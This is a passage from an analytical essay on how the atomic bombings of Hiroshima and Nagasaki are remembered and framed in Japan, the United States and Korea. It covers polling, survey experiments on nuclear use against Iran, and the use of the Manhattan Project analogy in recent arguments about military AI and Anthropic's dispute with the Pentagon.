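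Ten years later NHK replaced the two answers with four, ranging from clearly right to clearly wrong. The share of Japanese people on the "right" side almost doubled to 15.5 percent, but the share on the "wrong" side also rose, to 72 percent. Nishioka thinks both shares rose mainly because people who had been unsure could now say "probably". Age made very little difference in Japan, where 14 percent of people in their twenties and thirties and 17 percent of those over 60 thought the bombings were right.

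Pew asked 1,000 people in each country the same question in early 2015, which gives the best direct comparison with the United States. Pew Research Center's *Topline Results* (2015) show that 14 percent of Japanese respondents called the bombings justified, 79 percent did not, and 7 percent gave no opinion. In an article that August, Pew contrasted this with a 1991 newspaper poll, in which 29 percent of Japanese people had called the bombings a justified means of ending the war, and concluded that opposition was growing. A steady trend is doubtful, however, because NHK's figure in 1995 was 8 percent, lower than Pew's in 2015.

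NHK's own 2015 survey gives a different impression because it asked how people now felt about the bombings. About 49 percent said they still could not forgive them, while 40 percent said they could not have been helped. Though the second view was common, Fumio Kyuma lost his job as a minister for a remark close to it. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because a person can think the bombings were wrong and also think they were bound to happen in a war like that one.

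In 2005, most of the Japanese minority who defended the bombings said that the bombs had ended the war (61 percent), as did most American defenders (64 percent). But the Japanese defenders were more likely to cite Japan's responsibility for the war (29 percent, compared with 13 percent of the American defenders).

In the summer of 2026, an NHK poll found 59 percent of respondents in favour of keeping Japan's three non-nuclear principles and 33 percent against, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In a survey of 3,000 people by a Japanese polling association that summer, 76 percent supported keeping the principles and 77 percent opposed letting the United States station nuclear weapons in Japan, the Global Times reported. Even by the lower figure, a government that wanted to loosen the principles would be acting against majority opinion.

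### Mourning without an apology

On 27 May 2016 Barack Obama became the first serving American president to visit Hiroshima. The White House had announced that he would not apologise. He began his speech by saying that "death fell from the sky" on a cloudless morning, without mentioning who had dropped the bomb. Obama mourned more than 100,000 Japanese people, thousands of Koreans and a dozen American prisoners, and called for a "moral revolution" to match the scientific one. Afterwards he embraced Shigeaki Mori, a survivor who had spent decades tracing the families of those prisoners.

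Obama did not say whether Truman was right to use the bombs, so neither Americans nor Japanese had to give up their own account of the bombings. An apology would have been unpopular in the United States, where 73 percent of people opposed a formal apology in Gallup's 1995 poll and 20 percent wanted one.

Many people in Japan did not insist on an apology either. Tago and Inamasu (2016), who surveyed Hiroshima residents and the country as a whole, found that people tended to see Obama's visit as a sort of apology. Arioka (2016), in *Nationwide survey*, reported that 94 of 105 survivors' organisations called the visit "meaningful", and slightly more thought an apology unnecessary than necessary. Some groups that would not choose told the newspaper that it was too late, or that Japan bore its share of responsibility for attacking Pearl Harbor. Not insisting on an apology was not the same as forgiveness.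 In Chugoku Shimbun's *Summer of President Obama's visit to Hiroshima* (2016), 36 of 100 groups said they were still angry with the United States, and another 34 said they used to be.

Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, went to Pearl Harbor with Obama that December. He offered "sincere and everlasting condolences" to the Americans who had died there in 1941, but he did not apologise for the attack. The two visits were closely matched, and each leader could honour the other country's dead without judging his own country. The visits covered only what the two allies had done to each other, and China and Korea had no part in them.

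### Trump's comparison

Donald Trump used the bombings very differently on 25 June 2025, three days after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. At a NATO summit in The Hague, he said that he did not want to use Hiroshima or Nagasaki as an example, but that the strikes were "essentially the same thing" because they had ended a war. He repeated the necessity account without mentioning the dead, treating it as settled that the bombs had ended the war and using that to justify a new attack. Pew had finished its survey earlier that month, so his remark did not affect the results.

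Both cities objected. Nagasaki's mayor, Shiro Suzuki, said that if Trump had meant to justify the bombing, his remark was extremely regrettable for a city that had suffered it. Hiroshima's city assembly passed a resolution rejecting statements that justify the use of atomic bombs, and survivors held a protest. Toshiyuki Mimaki, a co-chair of Hidankyo, called the remark unacceptable. Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, said Trump did not seem to understand what the bombs had done and invited him to come and see.

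The national government was more guarded. When asked whether Japan would complain, its chief spokesman, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said the government had repeatedly explained its position on atomic bombs to Washington. Japan relied on American protection and had little to gain from a public quarrel about the bombings.

Neither government appears to have revised its account of the bombings in 2026, but the Japanese prime minister's language about the future has changed. *Japan, on A-Bomb Anniversary, Recommits to Disarmament* (Kuramitsu, 2025) describes how, at the ceremonies in August 2025, Shigeru Ishiba repeated Japan's commitment to uphold the non-nuclear principles. Sanae Takaichi avoided that commitment a year later.

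### How far the two publics have converged

Americans have moved somewhat closer to the Japanese view of the bombings, but Japanese opinion has not clearly moved towards the American one. In Pew's 2015 survey, 62 percent of Americans with an opinion thought the bombings were justified, compared with 15 percent of Japanese people with an opinion, a gap of 47 points. By Pew's 2025 survey, the American figure had fallen to 53 percent, which would narrow the gap to 38 points if Japanese opinion has not changed since 2015. The share of Americans who call the bombings unjustified has not risen, so many of those who no longer defend them may be unsure.

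The two publics are closer on nuclear weapons in general. In 2025, 69 percent of Americans told Pew that developing them had made the world less safe, and 10 percent said safer. In a 2020 online survey of people aged 18 to 34 by NHK's Hiroshima bureau, about 85 percent of Japanese respondents and 70 percent of Americans called nuclear weapons unnecessary. Japan Press Weekly's *70% of US youth think N-weapons are not necessary* (2020) reports that 42 percent of the young Americans found the 1945 bombings unforgivable, and 31 percent thought they were necessary.

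Americans and Japanese differed more on using nuclear weapons than on whether the world would be safer without them. In a 2005 NHK survey, 15 percent of Americans said they would accept using nuclear weapons when necessary, compared with 1 percent of Japanese respondents.

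## How can one event teach opposite lessons?

In 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, writers with opposite sympathies looked to 1945 for guidance. Celeo Ramirez, who blogs for The Times of Israel, retold the account in which the bombs were necessary and called the parallels with Iran "uncomfortable". Iran Daily, the English-language newspaper of Iran's state news agency, published an article calling the bombs unnecessary and accusing the United States of knowingly opening the door to the end of life on the planet. Neither writer had new information about August 1945, but they disagreed about what the story was about.

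### The parts of a frame

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, described how this works in his 1993 article "Framing". To frame an event, he argued, is to pick out some aspects and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. One sentence can do several of these jobs, and a text may skip some. The table applies his scheme to the American, Japanese and Korean accounts of the bombings.

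| | Necessity account | Victimhood-and-peace account | Korean memory of liberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A war that Japan would not end, and the lives an invasion would cost | Nuclear weapons, and what they do to people | Japanese rule over Korea and much of Asia |
| Cause | Japanese aggression and refusal to surrender | War itself, or the militarists who led Japan into it | Japanese imperialism |
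| Moral judgement | Terrible but justified | An evil that no purpose can excuse | A welcome end to an unjust empire |
| Remedy | Enough military strength to end or prevent such a war | The abolition of nuclear weapons | An honest reckoning by Japan with its past |

The first row explains most of the disagreement. For Americans and Koreans who hold these views, the problem was a war or an empire, and the bomb helped solve it. In the Japanese account, the bomb itself is the problem. People who disagree about what the problem was can agree on every fact of the explosion and still reach opposite conclusions.

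The last row is less closely connected to the others. Anyone who thinks the bomb was the evil has an obvious reason to want it abolished. But someone who thinks the bombs rightly ended a war could want more of them, want them banned, or have no opinion about the future.

The historian John Dower sorted accounts of the bombings by the kind of story they tell. In one essay, as Kuznick summarises it, he contrasted a "heroic" or "triumphal" narrative with a "tragic" one. In another, on the Smithsonian dispute, he distinguished three narratives: victimisation, in which innocent people suffered; triumph, in which a just war ended in victory; and tragedy, in which the Allied cause could be just and the killing of two cities' civilians still terrible. The three-part version is more useful because many people don't fit the stories of victimisation or triumph. In 1995, for instance, some Americans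 told Gallup that they approved of Truman's decision but would not have made it themselves.

Kuznick adds an "apocalyptic" narrative, in which the victims include everyone nuclear weapons might yet kill. He judges Truman mainly for risking humanity's future, and points to warnings available at the time. Stimson told Truman in April 1945 that atomic bombs might completely destroy modern civilisation, and in July 155 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition about the dangers of setting a precedent.

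### Dates, deaths, agents and alternatives

People can reach any of these verdicts without saying anything false, partly by choosing where the story begins and ends. The account that the bombings were necessary usually runs from Pearl Harbor to the surrender. Hiroshima's account begins on the morning of 6 August and has no clear end, because survivors went on falling ill for decades. The Korean account begins with annexation in 1910 and ends with liberation. Kuznick's apocalyptic account has not ended yet. Critics often challenge one of these accounts by changing where it starts or ends. The Smithsonian's critics wanted more about the years before 1945, while its curators had wanted to continue into the Cold War.

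Another choice is whose deaths to count. Kuznick complains that the triumphal account puts possible American deaths above actual Japanese ones. Newman makes the opposite complaint, that the public has come to believe "only the atomic carnage matters". Each identifies a gap in the other side's account. In the estimate of lives saved given earlier, including people in occupied Asia turned a possible net loss into a large gain.

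Pictures also affect the lesson people draw. Americans mostly know the bombings from photographs of the mushroom cloud, which show the explosion from a distance and contain no people. Survivors remember the flash (*pika*) and the blast (*don*), and many Japanese people call the bomb *pikadon*. Kuznick writes that in Japan, images of the ruined cities and of the dead and dying have replaced the cloud.

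People who tell the story also choose whether to say who was responsible. The inscription on Hiroshima's cenotaph has no grammatical subject, and Obama spoke there of death falling from the sky. By contrast, in the account that the bombing was necessary, Japan's leaders refused to surrender, so Truman decided to use the bomb. Naming people invites others to defend them, while leaving them out makes it easier for former enemies to mourn together but harder to say what anyone should have done differently.

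The lesson people draw may depend most on what they compare the bombings with. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025) describes the usual account, in which Truman had very little choice because the Allies were exhausted, the Japanese were resisting fiercely and a devastating invasion lay ahead. The bombs can look merciful compared with that invasion. The philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Scott Sagan and Gina Sinclair (2024) quote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the United States should have reconsidered its demand for unconditional surrender, because Japan, unlike Nazi Germany, needed only to be defeated and not "totally overthrown". The bombs look much worse if the alternative was a negotiated peace.

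History News Network's *What do the Holocaust and Hiroshima* recounts an Israeli argument of the 1970s about comparing Hiroshima with Auschwitz. The historian Muki Tzur had written that young Israelis were looking for meaning between the two. The essayist Haim Guri objected that Hiroshima was an "evil with a purpose", done to an aggressor to prevent greater loss of life, whereas Auschwitz was simply a crime without one. Tzur answered that he could not forget Hiroshima because it had put everyone, including Israelis, under the threat of a total weapon. He did not claim that Truman's motives resembled those of the Nazis. Both could be right, because Guri was judging the guilt of the perpetrators while Tzur was considering what Hiroshima meant for everyone else.

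### What a witness can know

Linenthal also distinguishes two voices in which people speak about the past. He noticed the difference at Pearl Harbor in the early 1990s, when park staff and survivors were arguing over whether to display a Japanese airman's uniform. The commemorative voice belongs to people who can say "I was there" and who know the event from what they saw and felt. People who speak in the historical voice discuss complicated motives, as well as consequences that hardly anyone considered at the time.

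American veterans and the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki both speak in the commemorative voice, while the Smithsonian's curators speak in the historical one. A soldier who was waiting to invade Kyushu and a woman who lost her family in Hiroshima may both be telling the truth about what happened to them. But the dispute over whether the bomb was necessary depends on what would have happened without it, which neither of them saw.

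People who served in the same forces do not all draw the same lesson either. In 1988 Noel Gayler, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, opposed any display of the Enola Gay. He told a museum committee that the attack was "genocide", regardless of any military necessity people later claimed for it. He also thought the mission was a "milk run" compared with those of bomber crews who had repeatedly flown into anti-aircraft fire.

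### The Iran experiment

The way people tell an event can change minds, though different tellings alone don't prove that it does. The clearest evidence comes from a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Entman discusses. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one response as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same response as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent did.

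In arguments about Hiroshima, the two sides usually cite different facts as well as using different words. The relevant experiments mostly test whether people judge an attack differently when given different facts and alternatives.

The best-known study is by Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth, published in 2017. They had noticed that people polled about 1945 never had to make the choice that American leaders are supposed to have faced. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) explains that they therefore moved the choice to a modern war. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a made-up news story in which Iran responds to sanctions by attacking an American warship, Congress declares war, and the ground invasion stalls. The president can send the army on to Tehran, which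 would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing its second-largest city, Mashhad.

Different groups read different versions. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later article by the same researchers, reports that when a nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 percent preferred the strike to the ground war. The researchers also asked people whether they would approve if the government went ahead, whatever their own preference. In CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2016), a summary of an early talk on the study, approval was 60 percent both when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and when it would kill two million. When conventional weapons would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 percent preferred the attack.

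Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans have no strong taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and that their commitment to sparing civilians is "shallow". On this view, support for the bombings of 1945 fell largely because people no longer thought about the soldiers whose lives were at stake.

The story, however, contained the main premise of the necessity account, that the only choices were a bloody invasion and the destruction of a city. Historians dispute whether that was true in 1945. In another version, the alternative was a peace agreement that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a religious figure without political power. About 40 percent still preferred the nuclear strike. Zhang (2017), reporting on a talk by Sagan for The Harvard Crimson, emphasised how strong that support was, but it was about 16 points lower than when the alternative was the ground war and a majority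 preferred the strike.

### Changing the numbers and the options

Later researchers have repeated the experiment with different people and details. For *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) gave the same story to 444 Americans in August 2019. They found that 34 percent approved of the strike, far fewer than in the original study, but the sample was young and came from an online panel, so the two studies' approval rates aren't directly comparable. As in the original, approval was almost the same whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people (34.5 percent) or two million (33.9 percent).

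*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a much larger version, with 2,957 participants in the autumn of 2024. The researchers varied how many American troops would die in the ground war. When the story did not mention troop deaths, 14 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 50 percent when 40,000 American deaths were expected. Support for killing two million rose from 15 to 36 percent over the same range. Even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth chose a nuclear strike.

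The researchers then showed everyone both bombs together. Among people who had first considered only the larger one, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, and 169 people who had chosen the ground war switched to the smaller bomb. One wrote that killing 100,000 instead of two million was "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had started with the smaller bomb, adding the larger one hardly changed total support, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. The comparison therefore made the smaller bomb more attractive to many people who had already been thinking about the larger one, but a worse alternative does not always have that effect.

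In Pew's 2025 survey, women were far less likely than men to call the bombings of 1945 justified. But in the 2024 experiment, women were more likely than men to choose the nuclear strike in every version that gave a number of American deaths and said the strike would prevent them all. Men were more likely to choose it when the story mentioned no deaths. The researchers suspect that women cared more about protecting the troops. If so, much of the difference between men and women over Hiroshima may depend on whether the question makes people think of American soldiers.

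The attitudes participants held before reading the story also mattered. Republicans chose the smaller bomb about twice as often as Democrats, by 43.5 percent to 20.6. Most of that difference disappeared among people with similarly punitive views on subjects such as the death penalty. Among the most punitive, about 47 percent of each party chose the smaller bomb. The most punitive participants were almost five times as likely to support a strike as the least punitive.

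### Asking about 1945 itself

The Iran studies are about a future war, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge Hiroshima. For their *Bulletin* article, Sagan and Sinclair asked 2,000 Americans about Japan directly in June 2024, repeating a question from a 1945 Roper poll. They found that 36.7 percent thought the United States should not have used any atomic bombs, up from 14.4 percent in 2015 and 4.3 percent in 1945. Another 20.9 percent wanted a demonstration on an unpopulated area first.

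The researchers then told the people who had opposed any use of the bomb that Japan was refusing to surrender, and asked them to choose again. Of these, 45.8 percent would end the war at once and let Japan keep its government. Among those who had originally wanted a demonstration, 82 percent would attack cities with nuclear or conventional weapons if it failed. Of the whole sample, 41.3 percent were willing to use an atomic bomb on at least one city, and over a quarter did not know what they wanted.

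Sagan and Sinclair take this to mean that opposition to the bombings is not very firm. That is a fair reading, but the article describes follow-up questions only for people who had opposed bombing cities. Some supporters might also have changed their minds if reminded, for instance, that the Soviet Union was about to enter the war or that Japan's leaders were worried about the emperor's future. The survey shows that one reminder weakened opposition, but it doesn't show that the opinions people held afterward were their real ones.

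Some people who opposed the bombings also had not accepted the Japanese account of them. Some respondents who would have ended the war without a surrender explained that the United States should stay out of other countries' business.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery made the most thorough criticism of this research in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated one of the main questions from the Iran study with variations, and concluded that most Americans believe strongly that targeting civilians is wrong and would probably oppose it in real life. Carpenter told UMass Amherst that they had used the most neutral wording they could. They also found that people were more willing to accept war crimes when the Geneva Conventions were not mentioned, as in the original story.

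A blog post about the replication, *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (2019), adds that only 12 percent of those willing to target civilians gave vengeful reasons. The share fell to 6 percent when people could answer in their own words instead of choosing between two terrible options. A related paper, *Breaking Bad?* (2020), reports that merely asking people for their preferences about war crimes worsens their understanding of the rules of war.

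The two teams disagree about whether the true level of support among Americans is 34 percent or 60 percent, but both have shown that the answers depend heavily on what the question mentions. That shared finding matters more than the true figure for understanding the effect of framing.

### Survivors' testimony and competing arguments

Survivors hope that hearing from them will change people's views, and some evidence suggests it does. Takashi (2018), in *How have A-bomb survivors’ testimonies influenced American high school students?*, analysed answers from 1,014 students in the Hibakusha Stories programme. After Lee Jong-gun, a South Korean survivor, spoke at a New York school in 2015, 49 students answered a question about his talk. Thirteen said their views of atomic bombs and survivors had changed significantly, and 16 said slightly. A year earlier, after the survivor Shigeko Sasamori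 spoke to 58 students there, nine reported a large change and 29 a small one. Many explained that they had not known what the bomb really did.

About three in five of these students reported some change, but most of them called it small. They were describing their own reactions, and no comparison group heard a different talk, such as one by an American veteran. It is also unclear how long any change lasted.

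Experiments provide better evidence about the effects of information than about the effects of testimony. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a campaign group's summary of work by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, describes two survey experiments. Vivid details of what a nuclear strike does to a city made people less likely to support one, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. People were more willing to support a strike when the decision was the president's rather than their own.

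Outside a survey, though, people usually hear more than one side. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) therefore tested messages about the law, military effectiveness and precedent against opposing ones. Most had modest effects that opposing arguments could reverse. The exception was a warning that American use of nuclear weapons would set a precedent and make adversaries more likely to use them in future. Valentino says in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that this message "stuck" even when people heard counterarguments.

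A single account can move opinion a long way when people know no other, as was nearly the case in America in 1945 with the account that the bombings were necessary. Its effect is likely to be much smaller once people know a rival account, which seriously limits what framing can do. The warning about precedent also lasted because it appealed to Americans' own safety, so they could accept it without accepting the Japanese view of the bombings.

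The research is still thin. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 relevant articles published since the Cold War, but only limited progress from scattered, one-off studies towards a coordinated field. The most direct test would be to give one group the American account of Hiroshima and another the Japanese one, then compare what each wanted done about nuclear weapons. None of the experiments above did this.

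### Whether interests choose the frame

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still think that frames explain very little about national memory. Perhaps people adopt whatever account suits them, and the account then gets credit for opinions they would have held anyway. Much of the history supports this. Conant wanted to protect the bomb's diplomatic value when he urged Stimson to write. Hiroshima's officials needed money to rebuild, and the American occupiers wanted to keep the emperor. Koreans had good reason to remember what freed them from colonial rule.

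The Iran experiment also offers some support. Most people who favoured the nuclear strike said that Iranian civilians bore some responsibility for it because they had not overthrown their government. According to the CISAC summary, the prospect of killing more civilians seemed to prompt such beliefs as a way of justifying the decision. Some participants may have decided to save the soldiers first and blamed the civilians afterwards.

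Interests are not the whole explanation, however, because a government cannot always change a memory that conflicts with its policy. Japan's government, which depends on the American nuclear umbrella, has been unable to do so. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) found that only 17.7 percent of the public opposed the treaty banning nuclear weapons and 7.3 percent were undecided, which leaves about 75 percent in favour. They then presented respondents with the government's policy arguments and with social pressure, but neither turned the public against the treaty.

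Japan still has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so the government's view of Japan's security has prevailed over public opinion on this policy. The memory of the bombings has had more influence on what politicians can say. Fumio Kyuma lost his job as defence minister for defending a view of the bombings, even though that view suited Japan's alliance with Washington.

Interests also fail to explain many individuals' views. Kuznick, who takes American students to Hiroshima and Nagasaki each summer, has been startled by how often Japanese people, particularly college students, justify the bombings by pointing to Japan's wartime atrocities and the emperor's guilt. They gain nothing obvious from this view. Interests explain which accounts get money, monuments and official speeches better than they explain what everybody believes.

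Political scientists face the same problem with leaders who cite history. When a president compares a crisis to an earlier one, the comparison may have guided the decision or may only help justify it to the public. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong proposed a way to tell the difference. He looked at what officials said in private, where they had less need to persuade the public, and asked whether the comparison explained details of their decision that their general aims could not.

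Khong applied this test to President Lyndon Johnson's decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam to Korea in private. Their wish to stop communism can explain why they intervened, but not why they chose gradual bombing over the heavier attacks that military leaders wanted. The comparison with Korea can explain that choice. In 1950 American forces had rescued South Korea and then advanced towards the Chinese border, which brought China into the war, and Johnson's advisers feared repeating that mistake. Khong concluded that the comparison had shaped the decision. He also found that the advisers used it badly, holding on to it even after George Ball, a senior diplomat, explained how Vietnam differed from Korea.

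Most famous uses of Hiroshima do not pass Khong's test. Trump publicly compared the strikes on Iran to the atomic bombings three days after the strikes. Stimson published his article defending the bombings a year and a half after they happened. Both men were justifying something already done, so neither case shows that a memory of 1945 guided the decision. Private discussions about whether to use the bomb again provide better evidence of such guidance.

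### Why the bomb stayed unused

American presidents considered using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam but never did. The United States lost about 36,000 service members in the Korean War and 58,000 in Vietnam, and the armies it was fighting had no nuclear weapons. If the necessity account had settled the lesson for Americans, their leaders should have been ready to use the bomb whenever they expected it to save enough soldiers.

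Fear of retaliation is part of the explanation, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and supported America's enemies in Korea and Vietnam. The bomb also had limited military use. Korea offered few good targets, and American commanders wanted to save a limited stockpile for a possible war in Europe. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that small nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam. They also warned that using them would encourage others to use them too, with American bases as likely targets. Half a century later, Sagan and Valentino's participants found a similar argument the most persuasive.

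Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks that calculations like these don't fully explain the record, and that a taboo also restrained American leaders. Some of the evidence passes Khong's test. In July 1948, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, Truman privately told officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women and children. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they must somehow destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. They saw the taboo as an obstacle, so they were not invoking it to justify a decision to hold back.

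The records do not show how much of this taboo came from Hiroshima and how much from fear of the far larger bombs that followed. Sagan and Sinclair doubt that the public shares the taboo at all, and warn that in a hard war voters might be "more of a goad than a constraint" on a president. They place more hope in leaders' consciences and in the legal training of senior officers. The difference between officials and the public could help reconcile the surveys with the history, because the officials who declined to use the bomb knew its risks in detail, while the survey respondents were reading a short news story.

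Framing did not determine the lesson in the United States, where for decades most people called the bombings justified while their government treated another use as almost unthinkable. The argument that the bombings were necessary helps explain how both could be true. It defends the bomb as a last resort in a total war against an enemy who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and few later situations met those conditions. A person could accept this argument fully and still want nuclear weapons never to be used again.

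Framing affects how people judge the event and which lessons seem obvious to them, but the lesson they draw also depends on what else they know and fear. Stimson, whose name is on the most influential defence of the bombings, urged Truman in September 1945 to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling atomic weapons. Kuznick, a severe critic of the bombings, calls this effort Stimson's finest moment. Newman also defended the bombings and supported the antinuclear cause. He thought the movement had damaged itself by condemning the bombings, because it lost the support of the B-29 crews, who had seen at close range how awful the weapons were.

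## How are the bombings used in arguments about AI?

Americans who want their country to build AI quickly, above all for the military, often cite the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that made the atomic bomb. People who urge caution tend to cite the scientists who regretted that work, or Hiroshima. One of the fullest uses of the necessity account appeared in March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions.

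### The company that would not sell

Erik Torenberg, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The internet isn’t just like real life, a top VC says*), largely took the government's side. In *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that they are President Truman in mid-1945. The United States has just "lost 50,000 soldiers" on Okinawa, a figure that includes the wounded. Casualty projections for the coming invasion "number in the millions", and the government has made so many Purple Hearts that soldiers wounded in Afghanistan will still receive them.

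Then a company called McBombalds telephones. It makes fast food and weapons, is run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and has built the atomic bomb. Truman wants to buy the two bombs in stock because they might win the war without an invasion, save American and Japanese lives, and strengthen the United States against the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer won't let him use them on cities, but offers either a demonstration in an uninhabited place or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near a population centre. McBombalds would keep its own bombs and the ability to turn the switch off.

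Torenberg argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, Americans can no longer choose whether to build such a weapon, only whom to trust with it. He says anyone who objects to the government having it must explain why somebody else deserves that power, and until they do, "America is all we have."

He is more cautious than this ending suggests. He grants that the right answer to Oppenheimer is not obvious, that the government will not always be the most responsible steward, and that eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe do not prove that the bomb was a success.

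### Whether the argument needs Hiroshima

Torenberg's case rests on five premises, and only two of them come from the necessity account.

| Premise | Part of the necessity account? | Needed for the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative to the bomb was an invasion with millions of casualties | Yes | No |
| The bombs ended the war and saved lives on both sides | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI is comparable to a nuclear weapon | No | Yes |
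| Somebody will build it, so the only choice left is who controls it | No | Yes |
| A company has no better claim to control it than the government | No | Yes |

Someone who thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was a crime could accept the last three premises, and therefore the conclusion. The government's ownership of the bombs also allowed Truman to halt further attacks on 10 August.

The first two premises make the company's refusal look harmful. Torenberg's Truman never considers promising that the emperor could stay, or waiting for the Soviet Union to attack. If either would have brought surrender within weeks, the switch would have spared the people of both cities, and many readers would side with Oppenheimer. Their answer would depend on what they believed about August 1945, which is a different question from who should control a weapon.

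Torenberg also reverses the real Oppenheimer's position. Oppenheimer sat on the panel that preferred early military use to a demonstration. The scientists who wanted a demonstration also worked for the government, and they lost the argument within it.

The history supports Torenberg's conclusion less than he assumes. If Wellerstein is right, the president did not understand what he had let the army do with the bomb, even though the government owned it. A company's directors would have been even less accountable, so this is no argument for leaving the decision to them. But it does make "the government" too vague an answer. Torenberg does not discuss which officials should decide, or what Congress, the courts or an agreement with a rival country might forbid them to do.

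His comparison with Anthropic is also loose. Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not a veto over how to end a war, and it has competitors, whereas McBombalds is the only seller. Torenberg's best reply is that a company cannot describe its product as a danger to humanity and then expect the government to treat it as ordinary private property. That is a fair challenge to Anthropic, regardless of one's view of Hiroshima.

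Andreessen Horowitz has money at stake. The firm promotes military technology companies, for instance in *Why Silicon Valley Turned Against Defense (And How We’re Fixing It)* (a16z, 2025). It also backs Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI rules, arguing that they would help China, according to the historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). The committee has raised more than 125 million dollars in a year. Torenberg's conclusion suits a firm that wants the military as a customer and few rules for developers, though an investor can be right about who should control weapons, and a standard notice under his essay states that such posts give the author's views, not the firm's. He would give the state authority over how AI is used in war but does not consider whether the state should also regulate how companies build AI.

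### Karp's arms race

Alexander Karp, chief executive of the data analysis company Palantir, had used the same history three years earlier to defend AI weapons in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for *The New York Times*. Karp (2023) accepted that fears about AI were "not unjustified" but rejected calls to halt its development. He wrote that America's adversaries would not stop for "theatrical debates", and that an arms race "of a different kind" had already begun. But he wanted barriers to keep AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, air traffic control and defence networks.

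Karp relies on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy and argued that the power to hurt gives a country bargaining power. In that argument the weapon works by frightening an enemy, so Karp does not need the necessity account, and he never claims that the bombs saved lives or ended the war. He mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki once, as the point after which Oppenheimer's feelings about his work changed, and does not mention the dead.

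He also ends the story early. His model for cooperation between scientists and government is the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic weapon. By July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the letter with Einstein, was petitioning Truman not to use the bomb on Japan. A reader who knew both documents might conclude that scientists can start such a project but can't control what happens to the result.

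Karp admires Oppenheimer's "bias toward action" and quotes his remark that when something is "technically sweet" you do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. In 1945, that left three weeks to argue about what to do with the bomb, between the first test and the attack on Hiroshima.

Karp acknowledged that Palantir had "a stake in this debate", since armed forces and intelligence agencies use its software to select targets, and wrote that its interests aligned with the country's. The next day, in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, Meyer (2023) urged readers to be cautious about his argument.

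Karp has since extended it into a book, *The Technological Republic*, written with his deputy, Nicholas Zamiska. According to the publisher's summary, Silicon Valley once worked with governments to secure the West's dominance and has since drifted away. The biographer Walter Isaacson, in praise printed with the book, called it a rallying cry for a return to the cooperation of the Second World War. The Nation (2025), a left-wing magazine, interpreted the book as a call for a new arms race run jointly by government and industry. But Karp says he wants less war, and that "you only stop war by having the best technology" and by scaring people (The Nation, 2026).

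### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

American officials also make the comparison. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The Department of Energy, which grew out of the original project, later called for a new one on social media. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to apply AI to scientific research in a programme called the Genesis Mission. In the order, he compared the programme's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project, which he credited with helping to win the war. These officials use the project as an example of a government that set a goal and reached it fast, and they leave out what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

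Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a response to the Energy Department, draws the opposite lesson. Scientists joined the project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but the race was largely imaginary, since Germany had given up its own effort by the time the American one gathered speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned on ethical grounds, but most of the other scientists carried on. Szilard warned in his petition that a nation setting the precedent of using the bomb might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The article argues for ending the AI race and putting the technology under democratic, civilian control.

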